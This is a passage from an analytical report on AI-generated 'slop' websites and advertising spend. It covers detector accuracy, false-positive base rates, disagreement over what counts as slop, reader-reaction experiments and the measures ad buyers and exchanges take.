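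The studies also differ on growth. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had barely changed since early 2025. Visokay's team found that AI's share of all pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years. A constant share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages as new pages are added, but this alone doesn't easily explain the acceleration. Site owners may be putting more AI text on pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions, which Graphite didn't count.

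These counts are less independent than they look, because Pangram supplied at least one of the detectors in all four studies and NewsGuard uses its software too. If Pangram's detectors systematically miss some AI-written text, most of the current evidence is affected. Graphite's other two detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero, showed a similar trend, which is somewhat reassuring.

### From pages to advertising money

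The TAG study measured spending, which can be distributed very differently from pages or sites. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, found 18 AI-written sites on subjects such as recipes and home life that all used the same Google advertising account. Together the sites had more than 290,000 posts, but they would add nothing to the TAG estimate if none of the study's advertisers had bought space on them.

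DeepSee, which supplied the study's domain labels, also keeps a block list of MFA and AI slop sites. Digiday reports that the list grew from 17,124 domains in June 2024 to 108,270 in May 2025. DeepSee classified 96,791 of the later total as slop. It also reported a 717% increase in slop sites over the year, which implies that it had listed about 11,800 of them at the start. Slop would then account for 93% of the list's growth. A block list can also grow because a company searches harder or rarely removes dead sites, so the number of active slop sites may have grown more slowly.

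The TAG study found 11,552 slop domains in early 2026. Even if all of them were on DeepSee's 2025 list, they would make up only 12% of its slop entries, so at least 88% of those entries apparently received none of the matched spending. Some of those sites may have closed, and others may have sold their ad space to advertisers outside the study or not sold any.

AI-written sites can make up a large share of all sites but receive a small share of ad spending. He and Govindan classified 7.3% of the English-language sites in their sample as dominated by AI text, and 20.9% of those that Common Crawl first archived in early 2026. Suppose that all such sites are slop and that they receive 2.4% of ad spending. The average AI site would then earn a little less than a third as much as the average other site if AI sites make up 7.3% of the total, and about a tenth as much if they make up 20.9%. Neither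 ratio seems surprising for obscure sites that compete with newspapers and established blogs.

Many AI-written sites aren't trying to earn money from ads. He and Govindan found Google's AdSense, a service that places ads on websites, on 16.9% of AI-dominated sites and 12.1% of the others. Ad companies that accept only high-quality sites, or that use more advanced auctions, were less common on AI sites (3.7%) than on others (6.3%). Many of the AI sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that use the text to attract customers, and advertisers lose nothing on such a site if it has no ad space.

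It is less clear how many people see the AI text. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones, and cites another of its studies, in which they mostly did not appear in Google and ChatGPT. The DeGenTWeb researchers, He and Govindan, searched Bing for 10,000 how-to titles, and for 63.5% of these the first 20 results included at least one AI-dominated site. Such sites ranked only slightly lower than others. Both findings could be right, since they cover different search engines. The French data on Google Discover also show that AI news sites can reach a large audience without ranking well in ordinary search.

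Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which is higher for sites that many well-linked domains link to. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the highest, which includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times. Based on their figures, weighting each domain by its PageRank would lower the overall share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. Links are a crude measure of visits and a worse one of ad spending, but the small reduction suggests that the obscurity of AI pages doesn't explain the whole gap.

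Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Visokay's team counted AI text, while TAG counted only slop. TAG found effectively no slop on known publishers' sites, even though some AI text has reached the web's most prominent domains. A university page that an employee drafted with a chatbot and then corrected counts as AI text for Visokay's team but not as slop for TAG.

On the evidence so far, AI use is also a poor measure of accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from their sample and found no significant relationship between a month's share of AI text and its share of false claims. But each person checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, and could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. The researchers did find that the average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among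 AI texts than among other texts. That fits the "little originality" part of TAG's definition better than a count of errors does.

### Judging a site by many of its pages

Detectors work best on long stretches of prose, and many web pages contain little of it. A page may have a menu, a list of links and a cookie notice around two short paragraphs. In one test by Dolezal and colleagues, the free detector Binoculars caught every AI text when the texts were supplied as plain text, but only 88.6% of them when they were inside a web page's code.

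*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) gets around this by classifying whole sites. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper's program picks random pages from a site, opens each in a browser and extracts the main text. It discards pages that are very short, consist mostly of lists, tables or links, or repeat text from elsewhere on the site. At least 15 pages must remain. Binoculars then gives each page a score, which is lower the more the text resembles AI output. The program calculates the nine deciles of these scores, which divide the pages into ten equal groups. A simple statistical classifier uses the deciles to label the site.

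Pooling results from several pages works because mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out. Suppose a detector misses 13% of AI pages, and a site counts as AI-written if the detector flags most of 15 pages. If the mistakes were independent, this method would miss only about one AI site in 4,500. In practice they aren't independent, because pages on one site usually come from the same model and cover similar subjects, so whatever causes the detector to miss one page may cause it to miss all of them.

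The researchers tested the program on 120 sites. Half belonged to real companies or bloggers, and the other half came from two commercial AI website builders. The program labelled every site correctly, even when it was trained on company sites and tested on personal ones, or the reverse. But with only 60 human sites, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5%. In a harder test on 1,315 sites that Common Crawl had archived entirely before ChatGPT's release, the program wrongly flagged 16, or 1.22%.

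DeGenTWeb is a later version from the same research group, with stricter filters and far more test data. He and Govindan used 10,000 sites from 2014 as human examples and made 1,172 AI examples by having language models replace the main text of each page. In nine out of ten trials, DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the AI ones. With one page per site instead of 15, it missed up to 15.2% of the AI sites. One site it wrongly flagged hosts the Bible. Binoculars itself relies on language models and can mistake text they have memorised for AI output.

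DeGenTWeb also rarely flagged human text that AI had polished. The researchers had language models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites, and the program flagged one to three of the sites in each trial. This is useful for finding slop, because TAG does not count an article as slop if a person contributed edits and an original perspective.

However, DeGenTWeb often misses sites made with newer language models. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the researchers made 67 sites with it, and DeGenTWeb detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. It did better with MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, missing 0% to 29% of each model's sites. Content farms that choose models by price may therefore be easier to catch than companies that pay for the best ones. Because DeGenTWeb misses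 sites written by newer models, He and Govindan treat their 20.9% as a minimum. They suspect that these models also explain why the share among new sites fell from 25.0% in early 2025.

Pangram's commercial detector still recognised the new Wix text, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a test on 660 Wix blog posts and 660 pages from 2014. The test cost about $100, or 7.6 cents a page, slightly more than the 6 cents that the average page in Mobian's part of the TAG study brought in over three months. That makes it too expensive to check every page before buying an ad on it. Checking 15 pages per site is more reasonable, at about $1.14, compared with the average of $71 that the study's advertisers spent on each slop domain.

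### Why most flags can be wrong when slop is rare

When slop is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false alarm rate is low. Graphite's first study used a detector made by the software company Surfer. Graphite tested it on 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT and on 6,009 articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of the older articles and missed 0.6% of the AI ones.

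Suppose 1,300 of 100,000 pages are slop, matching Mobian's estimate of 1.3%, and people wrote the rest. The detector would catch 99.4% of the slop, or 1,292 pages, but would also flag 4.2% of the human-written pages, or 4,145. Only 24% of the 5,437 flagged pages would be slop.

The table applies it to Graphite's older and newer tests and to DeGenTWeb. The newer tests used text from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

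| Detector | False positives | Missed AI text | Correct flags if the true share is 1.3% | If it is 2.4% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer | 4.2% | 0.6% | 24% | 37% | 96% |
| Copyleaks | 1.84% | 1.97% | 41% | 57% | 98% |
| Pangram | 1.84% | 1.40% | 41% | 57% | 98% |
| GPTZero | 1.36% | 0.07% | 49% | 64% | 99% |
| DeGenTWeb (whole sites) | 0.12% | 1.5% | 92% | 95% | 99.9% |

The same detector can therefore be good enough for Graphite's count, where about half the articles are AI-written, and poor at picking out rare slop pages. When slop is rare, false positives matter much more than missed slop. If 1.3% of pages are slop, a detector that catches all of them can wrongly flag only about one in 700 other pages for 90% of its flags to be correct. DeGenTWeb meets this standard in its own tests, though not with text from the newest models. The older version's false positive rate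 of 1.22% on real sites would make only about half the flags correct.

Counting only the pages that two detectors both flag can reduce false positives. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), GPTZero flagged 39 English articles from before March 2022 and Binoculars flagged 31, with no overlap. Among 2,909 articles from August 2024, GPTZero flagged 156 and Binoculars 96, and 45 were flagged by both. If 1.3% of pages were slop, and two detectors each had Surfer's error rates and made their mistakes independently, 88% of the pages that both flagged would be slop. This method also misses some AI text, as the small overlap among the newer Wikipedia articles suggests.

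The TAG study dealt with false alarms by having people check the pages that Mobian's system flagged. Mobian's error rates aren't public, but Surfer's can be used to estimate the work involved. Among 30,000 pages with 1.3% slop, a detector like Surfer's would flag about 1,630, of which roughly 1,240 would be false alarms. At two minutes a page, one person could review them all in less than two weeks. Without that review, the measured share would have been 5.4% instead of 1.3%.

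The reviewers also have to be accurate. If they wrongly accepted a tenth of the false alarms as slop and rejected a tenth of the real slop, the measured share would be 1.6%, and about a quarter of the pages they accepted would not be slop. DeepSee's domain labels apparently had no such check, though DeepSee may reduce false alarms by looking at many pages per domain, as DeGenTWeb does.

The calculation so far counts every AI-written page as slop. If 24% of the pages that advertisers paid for contained AI text and 1.3% were slop, a perfect AI detector would flag all 24%, but only about one in 18 flagged pages would be slop. A person or another program would still have to decide which of the flagged pages have too little human input and too little value.

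### Whether people agree on what slop is

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tested how consistently people judge whether a text is slop. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and derived seven features from the answers: density (how much a text says for its length), relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to search questions, some written by people and some by AI. They said whether each text was slop, then marked the passages that showed any of the seven features.

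Three editors judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs of editors scored −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. Kappa can look too low when one judgment is much more common than the other, so the researchers also used AC1, which is less sensitive to this. The AC1 scores were 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42, which the researchers describe as fair to moderate. On average, the editors called 34% of the articles slop. At that rate, the AC1 scores imply that two editors agreed on roughly half to two-thirds of the texts.

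These editors had already discussed the guidelines together, so more training might not have helped much. They agreed more about where the problems were than about whether those problems were bad enough to make the whole text slop. Depending on the pair, 65% to 80% of the passages one editor marked in an article overlapped with passages the other marked.

Relevance was the strongest predictor of the slop label, but it was also among the features the editors agreed on least, with an AC1 of 0.22. They agreed most on factuality, at 0.76. A company could make its slop labels more consistent by relying on factual errors, but it would then measure something slightly different from what readers mean by slop. The language models that the researchers tested couldn't reliably identify slop either, so replacing the editors with AI wouldn't yet solve the problem.

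Reviewers of ad space may well agree more often than these editors did, because an ordinary news article, or an AI imitation of one, is harder to judge than a 56-slide list of alarming moles. The editors also saw only the text, while a reviewer can look at the rest of the site and see that it publishes hundreds of similar articles under an invented author's name. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that "human verification" is consistent from one reviewer to another.

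Scholars also disagree about the definition. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) write that slop "has so far resisted formal definition", and they don't expect anyone to find a sharp boundary. They instead propose typical features: slop looks competent but lacks substance, takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and suits mass production. Their list doesn't include earning money or lacking value to the audience. They argue that slop can meet real demand for things that would be too expensive for people to make, and that critics have often dismissed popular culture and later admired it.

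Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, report similar disputes among 20 participants from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups at a Columbia University meeting in March 2026. The most persistent were about concepts and definitions. Some participants wanted a neutral term, because content that others call slop can have value for the people who make or enjoy it. One scheme in the report separates slop that makes money from slop that promotes a political or social cause. TAG's definition covers only the first kind, so it excludes AI-written propaganda sites without ads, which the Columbia group could count as slop.

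MINT Research's *AI Slop* describes an unresolved split between defining slop by the practice of making it and defining it by its content. TAG's definition combines the practice (mass production, the profit motive and the lack of human input) with the content (originality and value). A page can meet one set of conditions without the other, as with automatic box scores, which are mass-produced but useful.

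None of this rules out the "emerging consensus definition" that TAG reports. The vendors TAG consulted can agree on a working definition for their trade without resolving what slop means in art or politics. The trade associations did much the same for MFA sites in 2023. But the consensus is among those vendors, and the Columbia report, published a month before TAG's study, states that there is "no consensus definition" more generally.

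It is also easier to agree on a definition of slop than on which pages meet it. The study's two shares, 2.4% from DeepSee and 1.3% from Mobian, are close, but they don't show how much the two agree about individual pages. If both had judged the same spending and all of Mobian's slop was within DeepSee's, they would agree on 98.9% of the spending, with a kappa of 0.70. If they had instead flagged completely different pages, they would still agree on 96.3%, because both label nearly everything as clean, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

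Pew Research Center found a milder version of this problem when it compared two of Pangram's detectors on 62,370 pages. They agreed on 96% of the pages, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. If both flagged pages equally often, fewer than half of the pages flagged by either detector were flagged by both. DeepSee and Mobian are separate companies with a less clearly defined target, so their overlap could well be smaller. TAG could also test its human checks by having two people independently review the same few hundred flagged pages and publishing how often they agree.

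## Experiments and surveys on readers' reactions

A true impression on AI slop cost the study's advertisers about 15% more than one on a clean page, but spending records can't show whether the ads were equally effective on both. Readers who distrust a page might also think less of the brands advertised on it. Much of the research on this comes from companies that sell ad space or services for choosing it, and none of the experiments in this section used real slop sites. The next section covers the results of campaigns that avoided slop, which come closer to measuring sales.

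### Ads after AI-made videos

The most direct test is *AI Slop Or Not?* (2026), by OM Media Trials and Zefr. OM Media Trials is the research unit of Omnicom Media, which buys advertising for large brands. Zefr sells tools that let advertisers choose which videos their ads appear next to on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok.

The researchers recruited 4,917 adults who used a popular video platform at least weekly, half in the United States and half in Canada. Participants browsed a controlled mobile version of the platform, where the researchers assigned each of them a human-made video or one of seven types of AI video, followed directly by an ad. About half of each group, chosen at random, saw the test brand's ad, and the rest saw a control ad. All participants then answered questions about the brand.

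The results are "lifts", the differences in responses between people who saw the brand's ad and people who saw a control ad. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second call the brand innovative, the lift is 10 percentage points. Both groups watched the same type of video, so the lift measures how well the ad worked in that setting. Subtracting the lift after AI spam from the lift after human-made videos gives the effect an ad loses by running after spam.

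After human-made videos, the ad raised recall of the brand by 65 points, purchase intent by 9, the share who considered the brand high quality by 7, and favourability by 6. Recall rose slightly more after AI videos, by 67 to 70 points. Opinions of the brand depended on the type of video:

| Type of AI video | Viewers who took it for human-made | Effect of the ad, compared with human-made videos |
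|---|---|---|
| Depictions of young people | 10% | Better on some brand ratings |
| Art and creative expression | 13% | Better on some brand ratings |
| Satire | 16% | Better on some brand ratings |
| Spam | 14% | Worse on quality or credibility |
| Sexualised imagery | 18% | Worse on quality or credibility |
| Misinformation about public figures | 25% | Worse on quality or credibility |
| Brand boycotts | 15% | Not given |

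For the three types that did better, the ad raised ratings such as "innovative" and "refreshing" by 7 to 11 points, compared with 0 to 3 points after human-made videos. For the three that did worse, it raised ratings of quality or credibility by only 2 or 3 points, compared with 7 points for quality and apparently 11 for credibility after human-made videos.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers tested whether each lift differed from zero, but not whether it differed from the lift after human-made videos. Each lift compares about 614 people who saw the ad with 613 who didn't. For a rating that about half of people agree with, the difference between two such lifts has a margin of error of roughly 6.6 points at the researchers' 90% confidence level. The credibility gap of 8 or 9 points exceeds that margin, while the quality gaps of 4 or 5 points don't. The researchers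 also compared five ratings across six types of AI video. These thirty comparisons would produce about three false differences on average at this confidence level if the type of video had no effect.

The harm was also milder than some descriptions suggest. In the published figures, ads next to AI spam or misinformation still had small positive lifts, although Screenvoice's *Brands May Actually Benefit from Advertising Next to AI Content, per Study* (2026), which reproduces an Adweek article, describes participants as responding negatively to them. The lifts were smaller than after human-made videos, but there is no sign that the brand would have been better off not advertising.

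The published results by type of AI video don't include purchase intent, the measure closest to sales. The researchers report that brands in some sectors did worse after AI content overall than after human-made content, and Screenvoice singles out financial services. The purchase-intent question for human-made videos was about frozen treats, and an ice lolly brand may gain more than a bank from seeming "innovative".

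Zefr and OM Media Trials conclude that advertisers shouldn't avoid all AI content, and Kara Manatt of OM Media Trials recommends that brands get more control over which kinds their ads appear beside. Zefr sells that control, so the conclusion suits its business. The results do support treating satire differently from spam, though satire with an original idea behind it may not be slop. The results don't support buying ads beside slop as TAG defines it. Spam seems the closest of the seven types to that definition, and it was among those that did worse.

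Even the type of content only roughly predicts whether people will consider an AI video appropriate for brands. The share who did ranged from 33% to 76% across AI art videos and from 34% to 65% across spam videos, so the most acceptable spam video scored far higher than the least acceptable art video.

It is unclear how much of this applies to web pages. In the experiment, one ad followed one video, which helps explain why recall rose by 65 points or more. A visitor to an AI slideshow may pass 40 ads in a few minutes and remember none of them. Those ads could do little for a brand even if the visitor does not object to the article.

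### What people say they would feel

Surveys suggest a stronger reaction than the Zefr experiment found. DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026) presents answers from 22,000 consumers in 22 markets. Sapio Research interviewed them for DoubleVerify in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA* (2026).

AdNews' *Australian consumers dislike brands next to AI slop* (2026) reports that 52% of Australians said seeing a brand's ads beside low-quality AI content would worsen their view of the brand, while 16% said it would improve it. Across Asia-Pacific the figures were 42% and 29%, and Marketing-Interactive's *Is your brand caught in the AI slop?* gives 49% and 23% for Singapore. The survey covered 22,000 people in 22 markets, so each national sample probably has about 1,000. The margin of error for Australia's 52% would then be about 3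 points, so the difference from the regional average is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the question, as these articles report it, was worded to include the description "low-quality", and Marketing-Interactive's version adds "or spam-like". Few people would say they think better of a brand for appearing next to such content, and a question about badly written human articles might have produced much the same answers. Without that comparison, the survey results can't be used to separate dislike of AI from dislike of poor content.

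The 29% in Asia-Pacific who said they would think better of the brand are harder to explain. Some may have answered as if the question were about AI in general, which is popular there. In the region, 68% of consumers told DoubleVerify that AI-generated content had improved their online experience. If so, the survey understates how many people object to low-quality content.

EMARKETER's *Quality of AI outputs in creative can influence trust* reports that 43% of consumers feel negatively about a brand when its ad appears near low-quality AI content, and 40% feel positively when it appears near high-quality AI content. EMARKETER describes these consumers as global, but they may be North American, because its figures for brands' own AI-made ads (43% negative for "uncanny" ads and 33% positive for polished ones) match those PPC Land gives for North America. DoubleVerify's global figures for brands'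 own AI-made ads are 42% negative for uncanny ones and 40% positive for polished ones. That 42% is easy to confuse with the 42% for Asia-Pacific, which is for ads placed beside low-quality AI content.

DoubleVerify benefits if advertisers worry about these answers, because it sells a tool called AI SlopStopper. PPC Land reports that the company recommends avoiding low-quality AI content in every subject category.

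The Zefr study also asked people for their opinions, which can be compared with how the ads performed. In the survey, 81% of people considered at least one of nine types of AI content inappropriate for brands. The types included sexualised imagery and misinformation, so someone who accepted almost all the others would still count towards the 81%. When asked who is mainly responsible for an ad beside inappropriate AI content, 15% blamed the brand and another 23% blamed everyone equally. Yet ads after the least popular types of video were remembered at least as well as ads after human-made videos, and the measured damage to the brand was small.

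Answers to opinion questions can also be mistaken for experimental results. In one survey, researchers described a labelled AI video and asked people how they would feel about a brand advertising next to it. Screenvoice writes that 41% of respondents had a better opinion of the brand when AI content was clearly labelled, but the researchers did not test this by showing the label to only some viewers.

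### Whether readers notice AI writing

People can hold AI slop against a brand only if they recognise it as AI-made or dislike it for some other reason. In DoubleVerify's global survey, 56% said they could not consistently identify AI-generated content. DoubleVerify (2026) separately surveyed 2,000 British consumers with YouGov, and 41% felt confident they could.

Tests of whether people can actually identify AI-written text are more discouraging. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy, close to chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models daily for writing did much better and could point to specific clues in the text.

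The results also vary with the task. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers studies in which trainee teachers were 49.9% accurate at telling AI-written school essays from human ones, and medical-school admissions readers were 56% accurate on personal statements. But raters for a physical-therapy programme reached 97% and 99% on statements written for their own course. They may have known exactly what real applicants write, while few visitors to a recipe site know recipes that well.

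Viewers in the Zefr experiment seem to have found video easier to judge. Only 14% of those who saw AI spam thought it was human-made, although that figure leaves out people who couldn't tell. According to Zefr's press release, 32% of viewers mistook human-made videos for AI-generated ones, but that figure includes those who said they couldn't tell, so the share who were wrong is lower.

These tests don't establish how people react to a slop page. Participants in a detection test know they are looking for AI, while someone who clicked on a headline about moles is probably looking for information about moles. But a 56-slide article with invented symptoms may raise suspicions that a single well-edited paragraph would not, and it may annoy readers who never wonder whether AI wrote it.

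### What changes when readers believe AI wrote a page

Raptive, which manages advertising for independent creators and publishers, commissioned the study that comes closest to testing reactions to ads on slop pages. PPC Land's *Raptive study shows AI content cuts reader trust by half* reports that the 3,000 American adults surveyed saw five articles on subjects such as travel, food, finance and parenting, each with an ad from a relevant brand. AI had written half the articles.

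Participants who suspected that AI had written an article rated it 48% less trustworthy and 57% less authentic, according to Raptive's *The “AI stink” is real, and it’s costing brands*. They were 14% less likely to consider buying the advertised product, and PPC Land adds that they rated the ads 11% less trustworthy. Raptive reports that these reactions did not depend on whether AI had written the article.

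Because readers chose what to suspect, suspicious and trusting readers could respond very differently to the ad even if suspicion had no effect on their response. Someone who finds an article dull may decide that AI wrote it, and a person in a bad mood may dislike the article, suspect AI and reject the ad.

Raptive's study also made a better comparison. It told 300 participants that AI had made the content and another 300 that people had written the same content. If Raptive assigned people at random, a difference between these groups would show the effect of believing that AI made the content. However, neither account gives separate results for the two groups, and the groups may have been too small to show an effect on purchases. If 30% of readers would normally consider a product, a 14% fall would reduce that to about 26%, a difference of about 4 points. The margin of error for the difference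 between two groups of 300 is about 7 points.

Raptive has a clear interest in the result. It has banned AI slop from its network since 2023 and says that the sites it turned away went to competitors. If advertisers come to prefer human-written pages, that policy becomes a selling point.

University researchers have tested the effect of an AI label on readers and found much weaker reactions than Raptive did. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC page. For about half of them, a note at the end said that ChatGPT had generated the article. The polling company Verian supplied the participants, who were a random sample of the population rather than volunteers from the internet.

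The label reduced the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. It also made readers less interested in the policy but did not change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. *AI disclosure dilemma*, from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, reports a larger effect from two experiments with more than 4,000 participants. The words "AI-generated" lowered trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

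The wording and detail of a label may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a one-line notice of AI use did not reduce trust or subscriptions, but a detailed one did. With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the short notice. Slop sites with invented authors are unlikely to carry either kind of notice.

The different effect sizes suggest that much of Raptive's 48% gap comes from the kind of reader who suspects AI, or from articles that invite suspicion. This comparison isn't proof, because the studies used different articles and scales, and some participants probably overlooked the labels. None of the label experiments measured reactions to ads.

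Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, with either the original press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Some versions had a credit or an AI label under the picture. The study then measured a decision rather than an opinion, namely whether participants asked for the site's weekly newsletter.

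With the unlabelled photograph, 36.5% asked for it, compared with 37.0% for the unlabelled AI image and 37.2% for the labelled one. The researchers could rule out an average effect larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 points, but not a smaller one. Participants also had little idea whether the image they saw was AI-generated. Of those who saw the unlabelled photograph, 47% said it was, compared with 46% for the unlabelled AI image.

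People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but those beliefs were not randomly assigned, as in Raptive's main comparison. The researchers also asked about the picture after participants had decided whether they wanted the newsletter, so people who disliked the article may have been more likely to call its picture AI-generated.

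The labels partly solve this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random. Labelling the AI image raised the share of participants who believed it was AI-generated by only 6 points. If that belief reduced demand by 10 points, the label would reduce overall demand by about 0.6 points, far too little for this experiment to detect. An analysis that used the random labels to estimate the effect of belief found lower ratings of the site's quality, but its estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be useful. Adena and colleagues report no conflict of interest.

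Their paper also found that the type of picture made no systematic difference to demand among people who held the same belief about whether it was AI-generated. It reports that the AI image raised demand by about 10 points among people who misidentified the picture, but this compares people who took an AI image for a photograph with people who took a photograph for an AI image, so the two groups differed in what they believed as well as in what they saw.

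People don't always read less news when they trust it less. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The newspaper showed a random group how hard it is to tell real images from AI ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper, fell slightly, but their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% and more of them were still subscribers five months later. Worry about AI may send readers towards publishers they know, so a general loss of trust need not hurt ads on established news sites.

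### What a weaker reaction would cost an advertiser

PPC Land quotes Paul Bannister, Raptive's chief strategy officer, as saying that if an ad bought at a $5 CPM performs 15% worse than another, "there's your loss". The loss in his example is 75 cents per thousand impressions.

By TAG's figures, a thousand true impressions cost $7.08 on slop and $6.15 on clean inventory. If every reader of a slop page suspected AI, and suspicion reduced an ad's effect by 14%, an advertiser would have to spend $8.23 on slop to get the effect of $6.15 spent on clean inventory, or 34% more. If only half the readers suspected AI, the average loss would be 7% and the equivalent price $7.61, or 24% more.

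Both results rely on the assumption that sales change as much as purchase consideration does, and 14% is probably too high an estimate for the effect of suspicion alone. The total loss on slop pages could still be larger, because crowded layouts and poor articles can weaken an ad even when readers don't suspect AI.

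## What buyers and publishers can do, and whether it works

TAG advises advertisers to ask their verification companies whether quality checks such as viewability and invalid traffic distinguish slop from acceptable AI-assisted content. It also suggests that advertisers examine small and native-format exchanges more closely and review their suppression lists, which stop ads from running on named sites. It advises publishers to be open about their use of AI, use it responsibly and get independent certification, such as the Alliance for Audited Media's (AAM) Ethical AI Certification. In its summary of the full report, TAG adds that advertisers should control for content quality and choose their buying routes more carefully.

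The answer to TAG's question about viewability and invalid traffic is no, because both measure the ad and the visitor rather than the page. More useful questions for a vendor are which pages it labels as slop, how often it flags human writing by mistake, how much slop it misses, and how soon it labels a new site. An advertiser can partly check the answers by reading a random sample of 100 pages that the vendor flagged in the advertiser's campaign. If 60 of them are slop, the true proportion among all the flagged pages is probably between 50% and 70%.

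### Blocklists and new domains

In *Explaining made-for-advertising* (2026), Luís Rijo, the founder of PPC Land, points out that nothing in a bid request marks a site as made-for-advertising (MFA). Buyers and exchanges can therefore filter out MFA sites only if someone outside the auction has already classified them. With a blocklist, the buying platform compares the site's domain with a list of bad sites and doesn't bid if it finds a match.

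The best sign that blocking MFA sites works is the steep fall in their share of spending among the ANA's advertisers after the 2023 study. DoubleVerify launched a tool for avoiding MFA sites in September 2023, and several exchanges removed such sites around the same time. But the advertisers in the ANA's group also changed, so blocklists can't account for the whole fall.

The main weakness of blocklists is delay, because a slop site can earn money until someone adds it to the list. DeepSee's list grew by about 91,000 domains between June 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 270 a day. Flynn and Fischer published DoubleVerify data showing that ad requests to slop pages grew by about 21% a month between January and September 2026. If all the growth came from new sites, and each site made the same number of requests, a list one month behind would have missed 17% of September's requests, and a list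 two months behind would have missed 31%. These shares would be higher if new sites were also replacing old ones that had closed, and lower if existing sites were adding ad slots.

A reviewer who checks a site by typing in its address may see what looks like an ordinary blog. Rijo reports that the research firm Jounce Media found many MFA sites removed their ads for visitors who arrived directly, but filled the page with ads for those who came from social media, search engines or recommendation boxes. It is safer to arrive through one of the site's own sponsored links.

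### Waiting, and lists of approved sites

Rocky Moss of DeepSee told Digiday that buying platforms should wait a month or two before bidding on a site they have never seen. The delay would cover new sites that a late blocklist misses. But it helps only if someone classifies the site in the meantime or the site closes. Otherwise, the platform starts buying slop a month or two later. Owners of slop sites can also prepare for the delay by registering domains early, which costs them very little. AutoBait's operators used lapsed domains, and a buying platform may already have had some of them in its records. Honest new publishers would lose a month or two of income from every platform that followed the advice.

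Moss also recommends lists of approved publishers, which he says can still reach a huge audience while keeping an advertiser "completely insulated" from slop. TAG found effectively no slop on known publishers, which supports his claim. A list still needs regular checks, because a respected publication can be sold and filled with AI articles, as happened with the sites Brown Brothers Media bought.

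The larger problem is cost, because slop alone doesn't justify paying much more for known publishers. On unknown domains, 3.7% of impressions were slop. If those impressions are worthless and the rest are as good as impressions on known publishers, an advertiser has to buy about 104 impressions on unknown domains to get 100 useful ones. Known publishers would then be worth at most about 4% extra, or 5% if slop costs 19% more than clean inventory. Advertisers may have other reasons to pay more, such as avoiding other made-for-advertising (MFA) sites.

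Iesha White of the Check My Ads Institute told Digiday that blocklists alone are too blunt and that buyers should choose sites for their quality. A list of approved sites does this, but it also excludes every decent small site that nobody has reviewed.

### What exchanges can do

Advertisers can stop buying through small and native-format exchanges, where TAG found slop rates of 4% to 8%. Exchanges can also remove bad sites. According to Rijo, Sharethrough removed MFA sites from its standard deals and from custom private marketplaces created after 1 July 2023. MFA sites had made up 9% of the inventory in those deals. Teads declared its inventory free of MFA sites in March 2024, and Taboola began using Jounce's classifications for its Taboola Select network that October.

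These measures targeted MFA sites, so they would miss slop outside that category. Some also covered only part of what an exchange sold. Sharethrough's change, for example, applied to deals but not to its open auctions. Wired reporters later found Sharethrough serving banners on many of the Synthetic Echo sites that imitated sports broadcasters.

Scott Pierce, who heads fraud and ad quality at Integral Ad Science (IAS), wants exchanges to examine a site's content and reader engagement before accepting it, and to have people check the results. In *AI Slop Is The New MFA*, he also proposes that exchanges and buying platforms develop shared "content authenticity scores".

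Exchanges have a financial reason to hesitate before rejecting slop sites. In the Benchmark, exchanges kept about 12% to 13% of spending, and an exchange loses that fee when it rejects a site unless the advertiser spends the money on another site it represents. A large exchange with many good publishers can probably move most of the spending to them. A small exchange with 8% slop has more to lose and fewer other sites to offer, so the exchanges with the most slop may be the least willing to remove it.

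### Tools that evaluate each page

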